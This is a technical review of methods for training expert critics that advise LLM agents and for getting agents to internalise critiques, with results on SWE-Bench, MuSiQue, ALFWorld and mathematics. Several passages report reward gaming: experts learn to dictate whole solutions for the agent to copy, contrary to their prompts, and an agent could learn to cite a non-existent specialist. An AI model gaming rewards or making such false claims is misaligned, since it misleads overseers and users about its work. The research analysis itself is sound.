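In the first stage of their method, CTRL, Xie and colleagues ran each program against its tests and gave the model a hint for its critique based on the outcome. If the program passed, they encouraged brief praise. If it failed completely, they suggested starting again, and if it failed in part, they included the error message and the failing test. They then removed the hints and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the critiques.

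After this stage, revised programs were correct in 8.36% of cases, the same as with the untrained critic. The fine-tuned critic fixed more wrong programs (3.52%) but also broke more correct ones (3.03%). It was better at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones, though this didn't improve the revisions. The reference critiques probably trained it to confidently identify a particular fault, which is easy when the failing test is available and much harder without it.

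Gandhi and colleagues took their reference critiques from a stronger model instead. They ran two coding agents on 500 training tasks and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a critique at regular intervals. Each critique checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and then gives one or two sentences of guidance per error. The prompt forbids specific commands or code. Fine-tuning maximises

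$$\log P_\theta(f^* \mid z)$$

where z is the record of the episode so far, f\* is Opus's critique of it, and θ stands for the parameters of the small expert. The researchers kept critiques from failed episodes, on the reasoning that failure depends more on the agent than on the advice.

The small expert learned to recognise errors better than it learned to recommend what to do about them. In a sample of 132 critiques, a language-model judge rated 67% of Opus's as correct and specific, but only 29% of the small expert's. It rated another 53% of the small expert's critiques as broadly right but not specific enough, and 18% as recommending the wrong steps.

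To improve the fine-tuned expert's critiques, Gandhi and colleagues had it write ten at each point and used a judge to choose the best and worst, based on whether the guidance was correct and clear. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. Opus was both the teacher and the judge, so an expert could do well in both stages by matching Opus's judgements, whether or not the agent went on to solve the task.

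Even so, advice from the resulting four-billion-parameter expert raised the success rates of six coding agents by between 5.6 and 14.4 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. An eight-billion-parameter expert trained without the DPO stage raised one agent's success rate by 16.0 points. Each figure is the better of two results, one with critiques every five steps and one with critiques every ten, so the figures slightly overstate the method's benefit.

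More than half of the gain in success rate came from adding an expert, even without training it. The agent GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs when it worked alone, and its success rate was 21.6%. An untrained expert raised those figures to 70% and 29.8%, and training the expert raised the success rate to 35.8%. The set-up includes a reminder to submit once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, which probably accounts for much of the improvement with the untrained expert.

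The ban on specific code also limits copying. When the researchers lifted it for Opus, Qwen3-32B's success rose from 26.8% to 40.6%, but the agent was often copying. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks, more than 30% of the lines in its final patch came directly from the expert, compared with one task in 50 under the ban. Gandhi and colleagues call this "backseat driving". When the expert dictates the patch, the agent's score mainly reflects the expert's programming skill. The researchers' small experts did slightly better when they learned only from high-level critiques (13.8% against 12.6% with the same agent), presumably because they couldn't have written reliable patches anyway.

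An expert trained by imitation can also learn the wrong habits. Polezhaev and colleagues tested Agent-RRM, a model trained on another model's reasoning, critiques and scores. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 74.4% to 49.4% when it received Agent-RRM's comments. In the retail episodes they print, Agent-RRM mostly reviews what the agent has already done, praising well-chosen tool calls, and misses that the customer has since changed her mind.

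### Rewarding advice that works

A critic trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to imitate an existing expert. In CTRL's second stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, the frozen agent revises the program after each, and GRPO rewards the critiques whose revisions pass the tests. This raised the success rate from 8.36% to 11.76%, matching the untrained critic's rate when it was given the test results. The share of problems on which revision broke a correct program fell to 0.85%. After five rounds of critique and revision, the agent's success rate reached 16.24%. The same critic also raised GPT-4o's success rate from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds, although GPT-4o is better at programming than the agent and wasn't used in the training.

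*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of reward is incomplete, because a critique of a finished answer should both judge whether the answer is right and help the agent improve it if it isn't. The researchers trained critics on school mathematics with three rewards based only on the agent's answers. One was given for a correct final answer, and another was the revised answer's score minus the original's. Both made the critic too cautious, and it preserved correct answers but helped fix few wrong ones.

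It makes sense that the two rewards behaved alike. Subtracting the original answer's score takes the same amount off every critique of that answer, so it can't change which critique scores highest.

The third reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for leaving a right answer unchanged. This critic fixed more mistakes but also led the agent to abandon more correct answers. At the airline desk, the cautious expert would approve nearly everything, while the aggressive one would object to cancellations that the fare rules allow.

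Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the verifier's and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2 \, r_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if the verdict was. A penalty keeps the critic close to what it learned in the first stage. The method needs problems with checkable answers and a starting set of 6,000 critiques. In the preliminary experiments, the researchers generated such critiques with a small model and kept those that led to correct revisions, so they didn't need a stronger teacher.

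On MATH, a set of competition problems, a three-billion-parameter agent solved 36.9% alone. It solved 44.2% with a critic trained only by imitation, 46.1% with one trained using CTRL's form of reward, and 48.6% with one trained using Critique-RL. The critic's verdicts improved much more, from 69.3% correct with CTRL's reward to 82.8% with Critique-RL. Better judgement evidently only partly translates into better revisions. Leaving out the first stage of Critique-RL lowered the MATH score by just one point.

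CTRL and Critique-RL both work on finished answers, but a mentor has to comment before the outcome is known. Advisor Models (Asawa and colleagues) partly meets this need. A small model gives advice, a frozen agent acts on it, and GRPO trains the adviser on the agent's final reward, without any reference critiques. Depending on the task, the advice comes before the agent starts, after a complete first attempt, or every five steps during an episode.

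The tax adviser had lowered accuracy to 52.0% before training, but after training on 75 cases it raised accuracy to 76.8%. It then raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that it had never advised, from 67.2% to 85.6%. On coding tasks, the researchers rewarded both correctness and speed. An untrained adviser cut the agent's average number of steps from 19.1 to 13.7, but the share of issues resolved dropped from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained adviser, the agent averaged 14.4 steps and again resolved 61.2% of issues.

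The method can also teach the adviser information it was never given. In one experiment, five users each wanted film and book reviews of a certain length, but neither model was given these preferences. The adviser made up preferences early in training, but by the end it had learned the right ones from the rewards alone, and the reward reached 0.94 out of 1.

However, the adviser brought no significant improvement on a standard set of mathematics problems, where the agent was already about as good as the adviser could make it. Training the agent itself worked better when the researchers could do so. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, the agent scored 31.2 on a measure of overlap with the reference translation, 39.0 with a trained adviser, and 42.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

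### Caddie, step by step

Polezhaev and colleagues' method, Caddie, trains an expert specifically to intervene during an episode. The method needs tasks with a verifier and an environment that can return to an earlier state, but no reference critiques or labels for individual steps.

1. The frozen agent, Qwen3-4B, starts a task. The program picks a step k at random, between 1 and 10 for MuSiQue, and pauses the episode there. If the episode ends sooner, there is no critique.
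2. The expert, which begins as another copy of Qwen3-4B, reads the whole episode so far and writes 16 different critiques. Each must contain an analysis and some advice. A badly formatted critique gets a reward of −1 immediately.
3. The program makes 16 copies of the paused episode and adds one critique to each. The agent continues every copy to the end.
4. The verifier scores the endings, and each critique receives the score of its own continuation. An update then makes the critiques that did better than the rest of the group more probable. The agent doesn't change.

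If the agent runs N continuations per critique instead of one, the reward of critique i is their average:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\tau^{(i,n)}) $$

where $\tau^{(i,n)}$ is the n-th complete rollout with critique i in it.

Suppose the airline episode pauses after step 2, when the agent has looked up the five-day-old economy booking. In some of the 16 critiques, the simulated expert tells the agent to read the fare rules, in others to ask the customer why she is cancelling, and in others to go ahead with the cancellation. If four continuations end in a correct refusal, the update favours their critiques over the other twelve. All 16 continuations began from the same situation, so the differences between them come from the critiques and chance. Advisor Models lacks this control because it scores advice by the agent's response to the whole task.

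With only one continuation per critique, the reward still depends heavily on luck. A critique that gives the agent a 70% chance of success will earn a 0 three times in ten. With N continuations, the reward has variance q(1 − q)/N, where q is the chance of success, so five continuations cut the variance to a fifth. Polezhaev and colleagues tried this, but it took much more computation for similar final performance, so they kept N = 1.

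If all 16 continuations fail, the expert learns nothing from that group, so Caddie uses DAPO to replace it with a fresh one.

The researchers also tried rewarding a critique for its improvement over continuing without one. Late in training, nearly every critique may beat that baseline, which would reinforce mediocre critiques along with good ones. This variant improved early but later fell behind, although 20 validation tasks are too few to establish a ranking.

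The tests of Caddie used 200 MuSiQue questions and 134 ALFWorld games that the expert hadn't trained on, with eight attempts at each. In one version of MuSiQue, the agent searched 20 passages attached to the question, and in the other it searched Wikipedia. The agent could ask for up to three critiques per episode.

| Expert advising Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue, attached passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
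|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Prompted Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The prompted Qwen3-4B is the same model as Caddie's expert before training, so the difference between their rows is the effect of training. This effect is very large with attached passages and on ALFWorld, where the small trained expert also does far better than the much larger prompted Kimi K3. With Wikipedia, the trained expert's lead over Kimi K3 is within the margin of error.

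These results seem to conflict with the warning from Critique-RL, since Caddie rewards only the final outcome. The tasks may explain the conflict, because in the middle of an episode there is usually no finished answer to approve or reject. An expert can therefore be useful without judging whether an answer is correct.

### An agent that has already learned from rewards

Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the agent itself on MuSiQue, using rewards alone with a GRPO-style method, until it stopped improving. With attached passages, its score rose from 21.6% to 49.7%. This is slightly better than the 46.9% that the untrained agent reached with Caddie's help, and the reward-trained agent needs no expert at test time.

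They then froze the improved agent and trained a new expert for it. With this expert present, success rose again, to 63.6%. So the expert could still help after rewards had stopped helping, though nobody tested how well the agent would work alone after training on those mentored episodes.

The earlier expert, trained on the previous version of the agent, added only two points to the improved agent's score (51.7%). Its advice was presumably aimed at mistakes the agent no longer made, which is one reason some researchers retrain the critic alongside the agent. The pattern didn't hold with Wikipedia, where the improved agent scored 19.7% alone, 24.4% with the earlier expert and 23.4% with the new one. The new expert had trained only on attached passages, so this setting was unfamiliar to it.

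### Advising other agents on other tasks

An expert is more valuable if it can advise agents it didn't train with. Caddie's expert improved the scores of three such agents, all larger than itself. With attached passages, Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 28.4% to 41.6%, Qwen3.8-27B from 46.6% to 55.9% and Kimi K3 from 38.6% to 51.0%. With Wikipedia, the gains were between 0.8 and 6.2 points.

The researchers also tested the experts trained on MuSiQue on quite different tasks. The expert trained with Wikipedia raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 50.3% to 58.1% on the retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on the airline tasks. The airline test had 20 tasks with eight attempts each, so the gain amounts to six episodes out of 160. On DeepDive, a set of difficult web-search questions, the same expert raised the score by one point, and the expert trained on attached passages lowered it by four.

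Some of the expert's feedback was closer to correction than to critique. The training prompt told the expert not to carry out the task, but in the retail episodes it often named the exact function to call and the values to put in. One customer wanted to change both the delivery address and the watch in her order. The system locks the address once an item changes, so the address had to be changed first. Caddie's expert wrote out the call with the new address and the new watch but never mentioned the lock. The agent updated the address first and succeeded, but an agent would find it hard to extract a general rule from this advice.

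The most useful advice also depended on the agent's weaknesses. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and did best when the expert suggested a further search. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and did best when the expert told it to commit to its answer. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so these comparisons are descriptive and may partly reflect the situations in which they asked.

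### When the expert speaks

Designers also choose when the expert speaks, because even a good critique can come at a bad time. They can fix the step in advance or draw it at random from a range of steps, as Caddie does in training. They can also have the expert speak with a fixed probability at each step, or give the agent a tool for requesting a critique. Gandhi and colleagues used a regular schedule, with a critique every five or ten steps.

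Timing made a surprisingly large difference in Polezhaev and colleagues' experiments. With passages attached, Qwen3-4B had a success rate of 17.8% when it received one critique at step 3, 30.9% at step 4 and 33.7% at step 5. It scored 21.6% with no expert in the main comparison, so delaying the critique from step 3 to step 4 changed its effect from apparently harmful to clearly helpful. The best step was different for another agent. The reason is sometimes obvious, as in airline episodes, where a critique at step 2 could stop the agent from following up the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent had already committed to it. The researchers found no good explanation for other cases.

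A fixed schedule therefore needs tuning for every agent and task, and random timing will often put a review at a bad step. Letting the agent request reviews avoids this tuning, and Polezhaev and colleagues used this method for their main results. But an agent that is confidently wrong may not ask. The prompts counter this by encouraging requests. The ALFWorld prompt, for example, describes reviews as "part of the normal workflow, not a last resort" and instructs the agent to request at least one. Agents that did ask usually asked once.

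Letting the model request a critique wasn't always better, either. In one set of runs with Wikipedia, Qwen3.8-27B reached 25.9% with a critique at step 4 and only 19.1% when it could ask once, whenever it chose. Polezhaev and colleagues selected these runs to show that a fixed step can work better, so the runs are weak evidence of how often it does.

When trained on one agent's requests for help instead of random pauses, the expert did about as well on familiar tasks but transferred less reliably to other agents, possibly because one agent's requests cover a narrower range of situations than random pauses do.

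### What outcome-based training requires

Caddie has to continue the same episode 16 times, so the environment must be restorable. This is easy with a fixed collection of passages, and a simulated airline's database can be copied. A software project is harder because the copy has to include files and running programs, and a cancellation in a live booking system can't be undone to try different advice. The continuations also take a lot of computation. Caddie's experts trained for about 2,000 steps on MuSiQue, and Asawa and colleagues estimate that even a modest run of their simpler method, with 200 examples, calls the agent 32,000 times. For this reason, they trained the adviser with cheap agents and then transferred it to expensive ones.

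Another difficulty arises when the expert could do the whole task in one go. In Polezhaev and colleagues' experiments with mathematics, the expert began to write out solutions for the agent to copy after a few hundred training steps. The reward encourages this. If the agent always copies, a correct solution earns $R_i = 1$, the maximum, and its advantage exceeds that of any other critique j in the group by

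$$\frac{1 - R_j}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is positive whenever critique j leaves some chance of failure, so good general advice loses to a finished answer. Tasks in which the agent still has to gather information make the shortcut harder, because the expert doesn't have the answer yet. They don't rule it out, as the function calls in the retail episodes suggest.

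Polezhaev and colleagues trained only four-billion-parameter experts, so it isn't known whether larger ones would give better advice or just get better at solving the task. They also say that their experiments don't show that written feedback is better than scalar verification. A scoring model could guide the agent's search instead, as in the AgentPRM experiments. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, and nobody has run one for Caddie.

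## How does an agent learn from a critique so that it can act without the expert?

Caddie and the other trained experts advised agents whose parameters never changed. Training the agent too doesn't guarantee that it will keep the gain without the expert, because rewarding it for acting well on advice mainly makes it better at following advice.

The mentored agent chooses an action a from π(a | s, c), where s is the situation and c is the critique. The unaided agent chooses from π(a | s). Suppose the airline agent has just looked up the five-day-old economy booking and should now read the fare rules. It does so with probability 0.60 after a critique and 0.01 without one. Training with GRPO on mentored episodes raises the 0.60, but the update never computes π(a | s), so the agent could reach 0.95 with the critique and still be close to 0.01 without it.

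### Correcting for the missing critique

An obvious repair is to delete the critique from the record of a successful episode and train on the rest as if the agent had acted alone. But the record then contains far more good actions than the agent would have produced alone. The standard statistical correction is an importance ratio, which compares the action's probability in the two cases:

$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s, c)} = \frac{0.01}{0.60} = \frac{1}{60}$$

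The policy-gradient update multiplies the action's advantage by w and moves the parameters along the gradient of log π(a | s). For a simplified agent whose only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of reading the fare rules, log(p/(1 − p)), the gradient is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, an uncorrected update raises the log-odds by 0.99 and the probability from 1% to 2.6%. The corrected update raises the log-odds by only 0.0165 and the probability to 1.02%.

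The corrected update is small because sixty successes with a weight of 1/60 count as much as one success, which is what 100 unaided attempts would have produced. Song and colleagues prove that, in general, training on mentored answers with this ratio follows, on average, the same gradient as training on unaided ones. The correction is therefore unbiased, but on average it cancels the advantage that the critique gave the agent.

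Some of the ratios are also very large. If the agent cancels without checking 90% of the time without the critique and 10% of the time with it, the ratio for those cancellations is 9. In a long output, the ratios multiply. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less probable without the critique, the product is about 0.006, and if each is 5% more probable, it is about 130. In Song and colleagues' experiments, importance weighting made training unstable even when they clipped the ratios.

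### Training the agent to copy itself

Internalisation usually accepts some bias in exchange for faster learning. It is a form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Here both are the same agent: the agent that has read the critique supplies the behaviour, and the agent that hasn't read it learns to copy that behaviour. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{1}[r > 0] \, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

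where y is what the agent produced with the critique in view, x is the original prompt without the critique, r is the reward, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the reward was positive and 0 otherwise.

The loss for reading the fare rules starts at −ln 0.01 = 4.61. One step on the toy agent raises the probability from 1% to 2.6% and lowers the loss to 3.63. After six steps, the unaided agent reads the rules about 60% of the time, as often as it originally did with the critique. The importance-weighted version would need more than 60 successful examples to reach that rate, assuming the mentored probability stays at 0.60.

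The drawback is that the agent copies whatever it did after the critique, including actions that made sense only because of the critique. For example, if the expert's advice relied on facts hidden from the agent, the agent learns to act as if it knew them.

### Learning from the second answer

Song and colleagues call their approach RL from Text Feedback. The self-distillation variant works like this:

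1. The agent answers the same question several times and receives a reward for each answer.
2. The simulated expert critiques an answer.
3. The agent answers again, with its first answer and the critique in view.
4. The update changes the probability of the second answer given the original question alone. Ordinary GRPO on both answers continues alongside.

The feedback comes between two complete attempts. The advantage of the i-th second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the group's N first answers:

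$$A_i = R(y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_0^j)$$

where $y_0$ stands for first answers and $y_1$ for second ones. GRPO would normally subtract the average of the second answers, which causes trouble when the critiques work well. If 95% of second answers are correct, all eight in a group are correct 66% of the time, every advantage is then zero, and the agent learns nothing from an expert who is nearly always right. Subtracting the average first answer avoids this. If only 1% of first answers succeed, a correct second answer has an advantage of 0.99, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent learns to succeed without help.

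The researchers dropped the importance ratio because they judged that its variance did more harm than the bias it removes. They also tried the simple loss from the previous section, which trains the agent to copy only correct second answers. That loss did worse, probably because the agent learns nothing from the incorrect ones.

A second variant, feedback modelling, never trains the agent on improved answers. It trains the agent to predict the critique, using the objective

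$$J(\pi) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)\big]$$

where J is the usual expected reward over both answers, λ sets the importance of the prediction task, and c is the critique that the expert wrote about answer y to prompt x. It isn't obvious why this should help, since being able to describe a mistake is different from avoiding it. The researchers' explanation is that the critic and the agent share the same internal representation of the problem. When successes are rare, rewards give reliable information about only a few aspects of that representation, while critiques give information about many more. Their proof covers a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of rollouts, so it is better read as a plausible mechanism than as an account of what happened in the experiments.

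Both variants beat reward-only GRPO on all nine comparisons, with no critiques at test time.

| Test | Reward-only GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.125 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.385 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 0.558 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
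| LitBench (out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The two results missing from the table are for AIME 2024, a test of 30 problems, where the gains were at most 3 percentage points. The large gains came on puzzles where the training and test questions were of the same kind. The gains were 2 to 8 points on mathematics, where the training and test questions differed more.

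The content of the critiques mattered, because self-distillation did clearly worse when the researchers replaced them with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Some of the improvement may still come from knowledge the agent absorbed from the expert, which was almost 30 times its size and was not available in reward-only training.

Feedback modelling also lets the agent critique its own answers at test time and revise them. This raised its scores further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

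### Attempt, reflection and second attempt

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its own critiques, called reflections, after seeing how an attempt turned out, rather than relying on a separate expert.

1. The agent attempts the task. The environment returns a reward and short messages, for example that the agent fell into a hole.
2. If the reward is below 1, the agent writes a reflection on what it should change. It can also read a stored reflection from an earlier task that led to a success.
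3. The agent starts again from the beginning, with the reflection in its prompt.
4. GRPO trains both attempts and the reflection, which receives the reward of the second attempt.
5. The distillation loss given above trains the agent to reproduce successful second attempts from the original prompt.

The researchers treat both attempts as one episode, but in this report's terms the critique arrives between two episodes. They tested the method on two grid puzzles and a search task. In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. The researchers withheld the rules and replaced the usual symbols with arbitrary letters, so the agent had to work out both. In HotpotQA, the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions that combine facts from several articles. The reward-only baseline was GRPO with ten attempts per task. The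 new method used four first attempts and up to four second attempts, which roughly equalised the computation.

| Model and task | Reward-only GRPO | Full method | Second attempt without a reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
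| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The gains reported in the abstract, up to 81% in multi-step environments and 11% in tool use, are in percentage points. Scores rose from 0.06 to 0.87 on Sokoban, a fourteenfold increase, and from 0.45 to 0.56 on HotpotQA, a relative increase of about 24%.

The last column shows a version in which the agent saw its whole first attempt and a generic instruction to do better, but wrote no reflection. It still reached 0.59 on Sokoban, so 53 of the 81 points came from trying again and distilling the successes, and 28 came from the reflections. On FrozenLake, however, the same version reached only 0.60, well below the 0.86 from reward-only training. Trying again is therefore not a reliable substitute for a critique, although it is unclear why it lowered performance so much on FrozenLake.

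Storing reflections for later tasks made little difference in most cases. It raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.08 on FrozenLake and lowered Olmo3-7B's by 0.04 on Sokoban. Shi and colleagues suspect that a weaker model stores inaccurate reflections early on and then keeps reading them.

### How much should a mentored success count?

Once the critique is removed from the prompt, the training algorithm needs a rule for how strongly to reinforce actions that the agent would rarely have taken alone. Two methods use opposite rules, with reported gains for both.

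In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under reward-only training. The model still failed 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. When told that its answer was wrong, it corrected its answers to only 7% of these questions, and also giving it the right final answer didn't help. With a step-by-step critique, it corrected 55%. So the model could solve many of these questions, but it wasn't finding the solutions through its own exploration.

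In this method, every answer gets a critique, and the verdict at the end of a step-by-step critique also sets the reward. The feedback again comes between attempts. The agent revises its answers only when the whole group is wrong, and the algorithm then adds a few of the revisions to the group, correct ones first. If one correct revision joins eight failures, the average reward is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failure gets −0.11 (this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation). Without the revision, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no gradient.

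For the tokens of a revised answer, the algorithm replaces the usual probability ratio with

$$\rho = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \gamma}$$

where π is the token's probability without the critique and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This curve is steep when π is small and flat when π is large. With γ = 0.1, it is about 80 times steeper at a probability of 1% than at 90%, so training concentrates on correct tokens that the agent still finds unlikely. Reading the fare rules would be a typical case.

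On eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, this raised the average score from 42.7% to 47.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 64.5% to 68.3% for Qwen3-8B, compared with the better of two reward-only baselines. (The gains of 15 to 21.6 points in the abstract are relative to the untrained models.)

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time, starting from GRPO at 41.2%. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model added 1.5 points. Adding a randomly chosen revision added 0.6, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and favouring improbable tokens added 3.1. The order of these changes could affect the numbers, but the critiques seem to have helped the unaided agent very little until the algorithm gave enough weight to the changes they led to.

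The source of the critiques mattered less. With GPT-4o as the expert, Qwen3-8B reached 68.3%, and when it critiqued itself it reached 68.1%.

In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) reinforce improbable tokens less. One model acts as both agent and critic, with a different prompt for each role. After a failed attempt, the critic writes a critique and the agent tries again from the start. This repeats until the agent succeeds or reaches a limit, so the feedback comes between attempts here too. The critic's reward is 1 if the next attempt succeeds; otherwise, it is the change in the agent's reward. The algorithm computes advantages separately for attempts and critiques because a reward means something different for each.

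To teach the agent to act without the critiques, the algorithm removes them from the prompts of the revised attempts. It then multiplies each token's update by the importance ratio from the start of this section, capped to prevent extreme weights. Each token has its own ratio, whereas the full correction multiplies the ratios over the whole output, so the weights vary much less.

In the airline example, the token that commits the agent to reading the fare rules gets a weight of 1/60. The rest of the tool call probably gets a weight near 1, because once the agent has started the call, it can finish it equally well with or without the critique. ICRL would therefore mostly reinforce how the agent carries out the decision and hardly reinforce the decision itself. If a critique only raised the right action's probability from 0.30 to 0.60, the weight would be 1/2. The method should work best when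 the agent was already fairly likely to do what the critique advises.

| Average score without critiques | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, agent tasks | 49.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, agent tasks | 52.8% | 56.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 68.3% | 73.3% | 75.3% |

The agent tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, simulated shopping in WebShop and four sets of search questions. With the smaller model, ICRL raised success from 81% to 92.5% on ALFWorld and from 63.5% to 74.5% on WebShop, but only from 14% to 16% on MuSiQue, one of the question sets.

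ICRL's lead over Critique-GRPO is 1.1 to 2.0 points, which may be too small to mean much. The methods also differ in more than their weighting, because ICRL trains its critic and lets the agent retry after a failure even if other attempts in the group succeeded. The other evidence tends to count against giving mentored actions less weight. Song and colleagues got their best results without importance ratios, and Critique-GRPO's largest single gain came from favouring improbable tokens. A direct test would compare all three weightings with the same critic, model and tasks.

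### Learning without a second attempt

The methods so far have the agent make a second attempt and then train on it. SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead uses feedback received after the first attempt to reassess that attempt token by token, without having the agent try again.

After an attempt y at question x, the algorithm puts the feedback f into the prompt of a copy of the agent. This informed copy reads the original attempt and computes how probable each possible next token would have been, given the feedback. The agent then trains to match those probabilities without the feedback:

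$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before token t. The loss amounts to a policy gradient in which each possible token has its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

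If we treat the airline agent's choice as a single token, the advantage is ln(0.60/0.01) = +4.1 for reading the fare rules and ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.2 for cancelling without checking. GRPO would give every token in the rollout the same advantage. SDPO also considers the 100 most probable tokens at each point, so it can make reading the rules more probable even if the agent didn't read them in this attempt.

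The action becomes more probable only slowly at first, because the gradient is proportional to the agent's current probability of taking it. If a toy agent's remaining options have a combined probability of 0.09 without the feedback and 0.30 with it, the first step raises the agent's log-odds by about 0.06, compared with 0.99 for copying a successful second attempt. In practice, the researchers used a related, symmetric divergence, which they found more stable.

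SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2% on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and the agent's own successful solutions. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Averaging the advantages across each attempt into one number gave a worse result than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both the content of the feedback and its precise placement within the attempt helped.

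The gains on tool use were much smaller. The agent had to choose the right call for a user's request, and its only feedback was its own successes. After five hours of training, SDPO scored 68.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.7% for GRPO. With Olmo3-7B, it scored 62.1%, below GRPO's 65.0%.

SDPO depends on the agent's ability to understand feedback. It did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 model, and worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family. Combining advantage estimates from both methods helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly reduced the scores of larger ones.

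Training also worked better when the informed copy changed more slowly than the agent or stayed fixed. When the copy always used the agent's latest parameters, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Training with a copy frozen at the start reached 48.8%, and with one that changed slowly with the agent, it reached 50.6%. By the end, the agent scored higher without feedback than the initial copy had with it, so the agent wasn't limited to what its first teacher could do.

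*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) describes a closely related experiment with critiques, although none of the feedback came from a simulated expert. The researchers first gave the informed copy a reference solution and checked whether its probabilities changed at the agent's mistakes. The changes at mistakes overlapped with those at control points. When a critique replaced the solution, the two separated, and the copy began to assign lower probability to the agent's continuation just after the flagged sentence. The critic had seen only the same reference solution, so the critique let the copy use information it had already been given. The sentence quoted in the critique determined where the copy reacted, and the stated reason determined how. The agent's critiques of its own work produced most of the improvement over GRPO that the better-informed critiques did.

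### Critiques in the middle of an episode

These methods all give the critique after the attempt is over, even in ALFWorld and WebShop, where an attempt takes many steps. In principle, the same losses could work with an expert that gives critiques during the episode. One could delete the critique from the record and train the agent on its later actions as if it had chosen them without help.

The critique stays in the agent's context for the rest of the episode, so deleting it changes the context for every later action. If the agent told the customer that "our fares specialist has confirmed this", distillation would teach it to say so even when there is no specialist. A designer would have to filter out such references or ask the expert to write advice that the agent can follow without mentioning it.

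Errors on single decisions also compound over an episode. If an episode contains three decisions that needed advice, and the trained agent gets each right 80% of the time, it gets all three right in 51% of episodes. A test of single decisions without the expert could therefore look encouraging even though the agent fails about half of its customers.

Mentored episodes also leave a gap in the agent's practice, because they record only the situations that a mentored agent reaches, which are mostly good ones. If the unaided agent skips the fare rules anyway, it reaches a situation that the record doesn't cover. SDPO avoids this problem by training on the agent's own unaided attempts. On the programming problems, this worked better than imitating the informed copy's successful answers, which reached only 42.7%. An in-episode version could let the agent finish without interruptions and only then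 ask the expert to comment on each step, but the comments would come too late to save the current episode.

### Withdrawing the help

If the agent will work alone, it has to practise alone at some point. The methods above give help only after failure, so help fades as the agent improves rather than on a fixed schedule. If p is the agent's unaided success rate on a task, *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* and ICRL provide a critique with probability 1 − p, when the first attempt fails. Critique-GRPO lets the agent revise its answers only when a whole group fails, which has probability (1 − p)⁸ for groups of eight.

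| Unaided success rate | Help after each failure | Help only if all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% of first attempts | 92% of groups |
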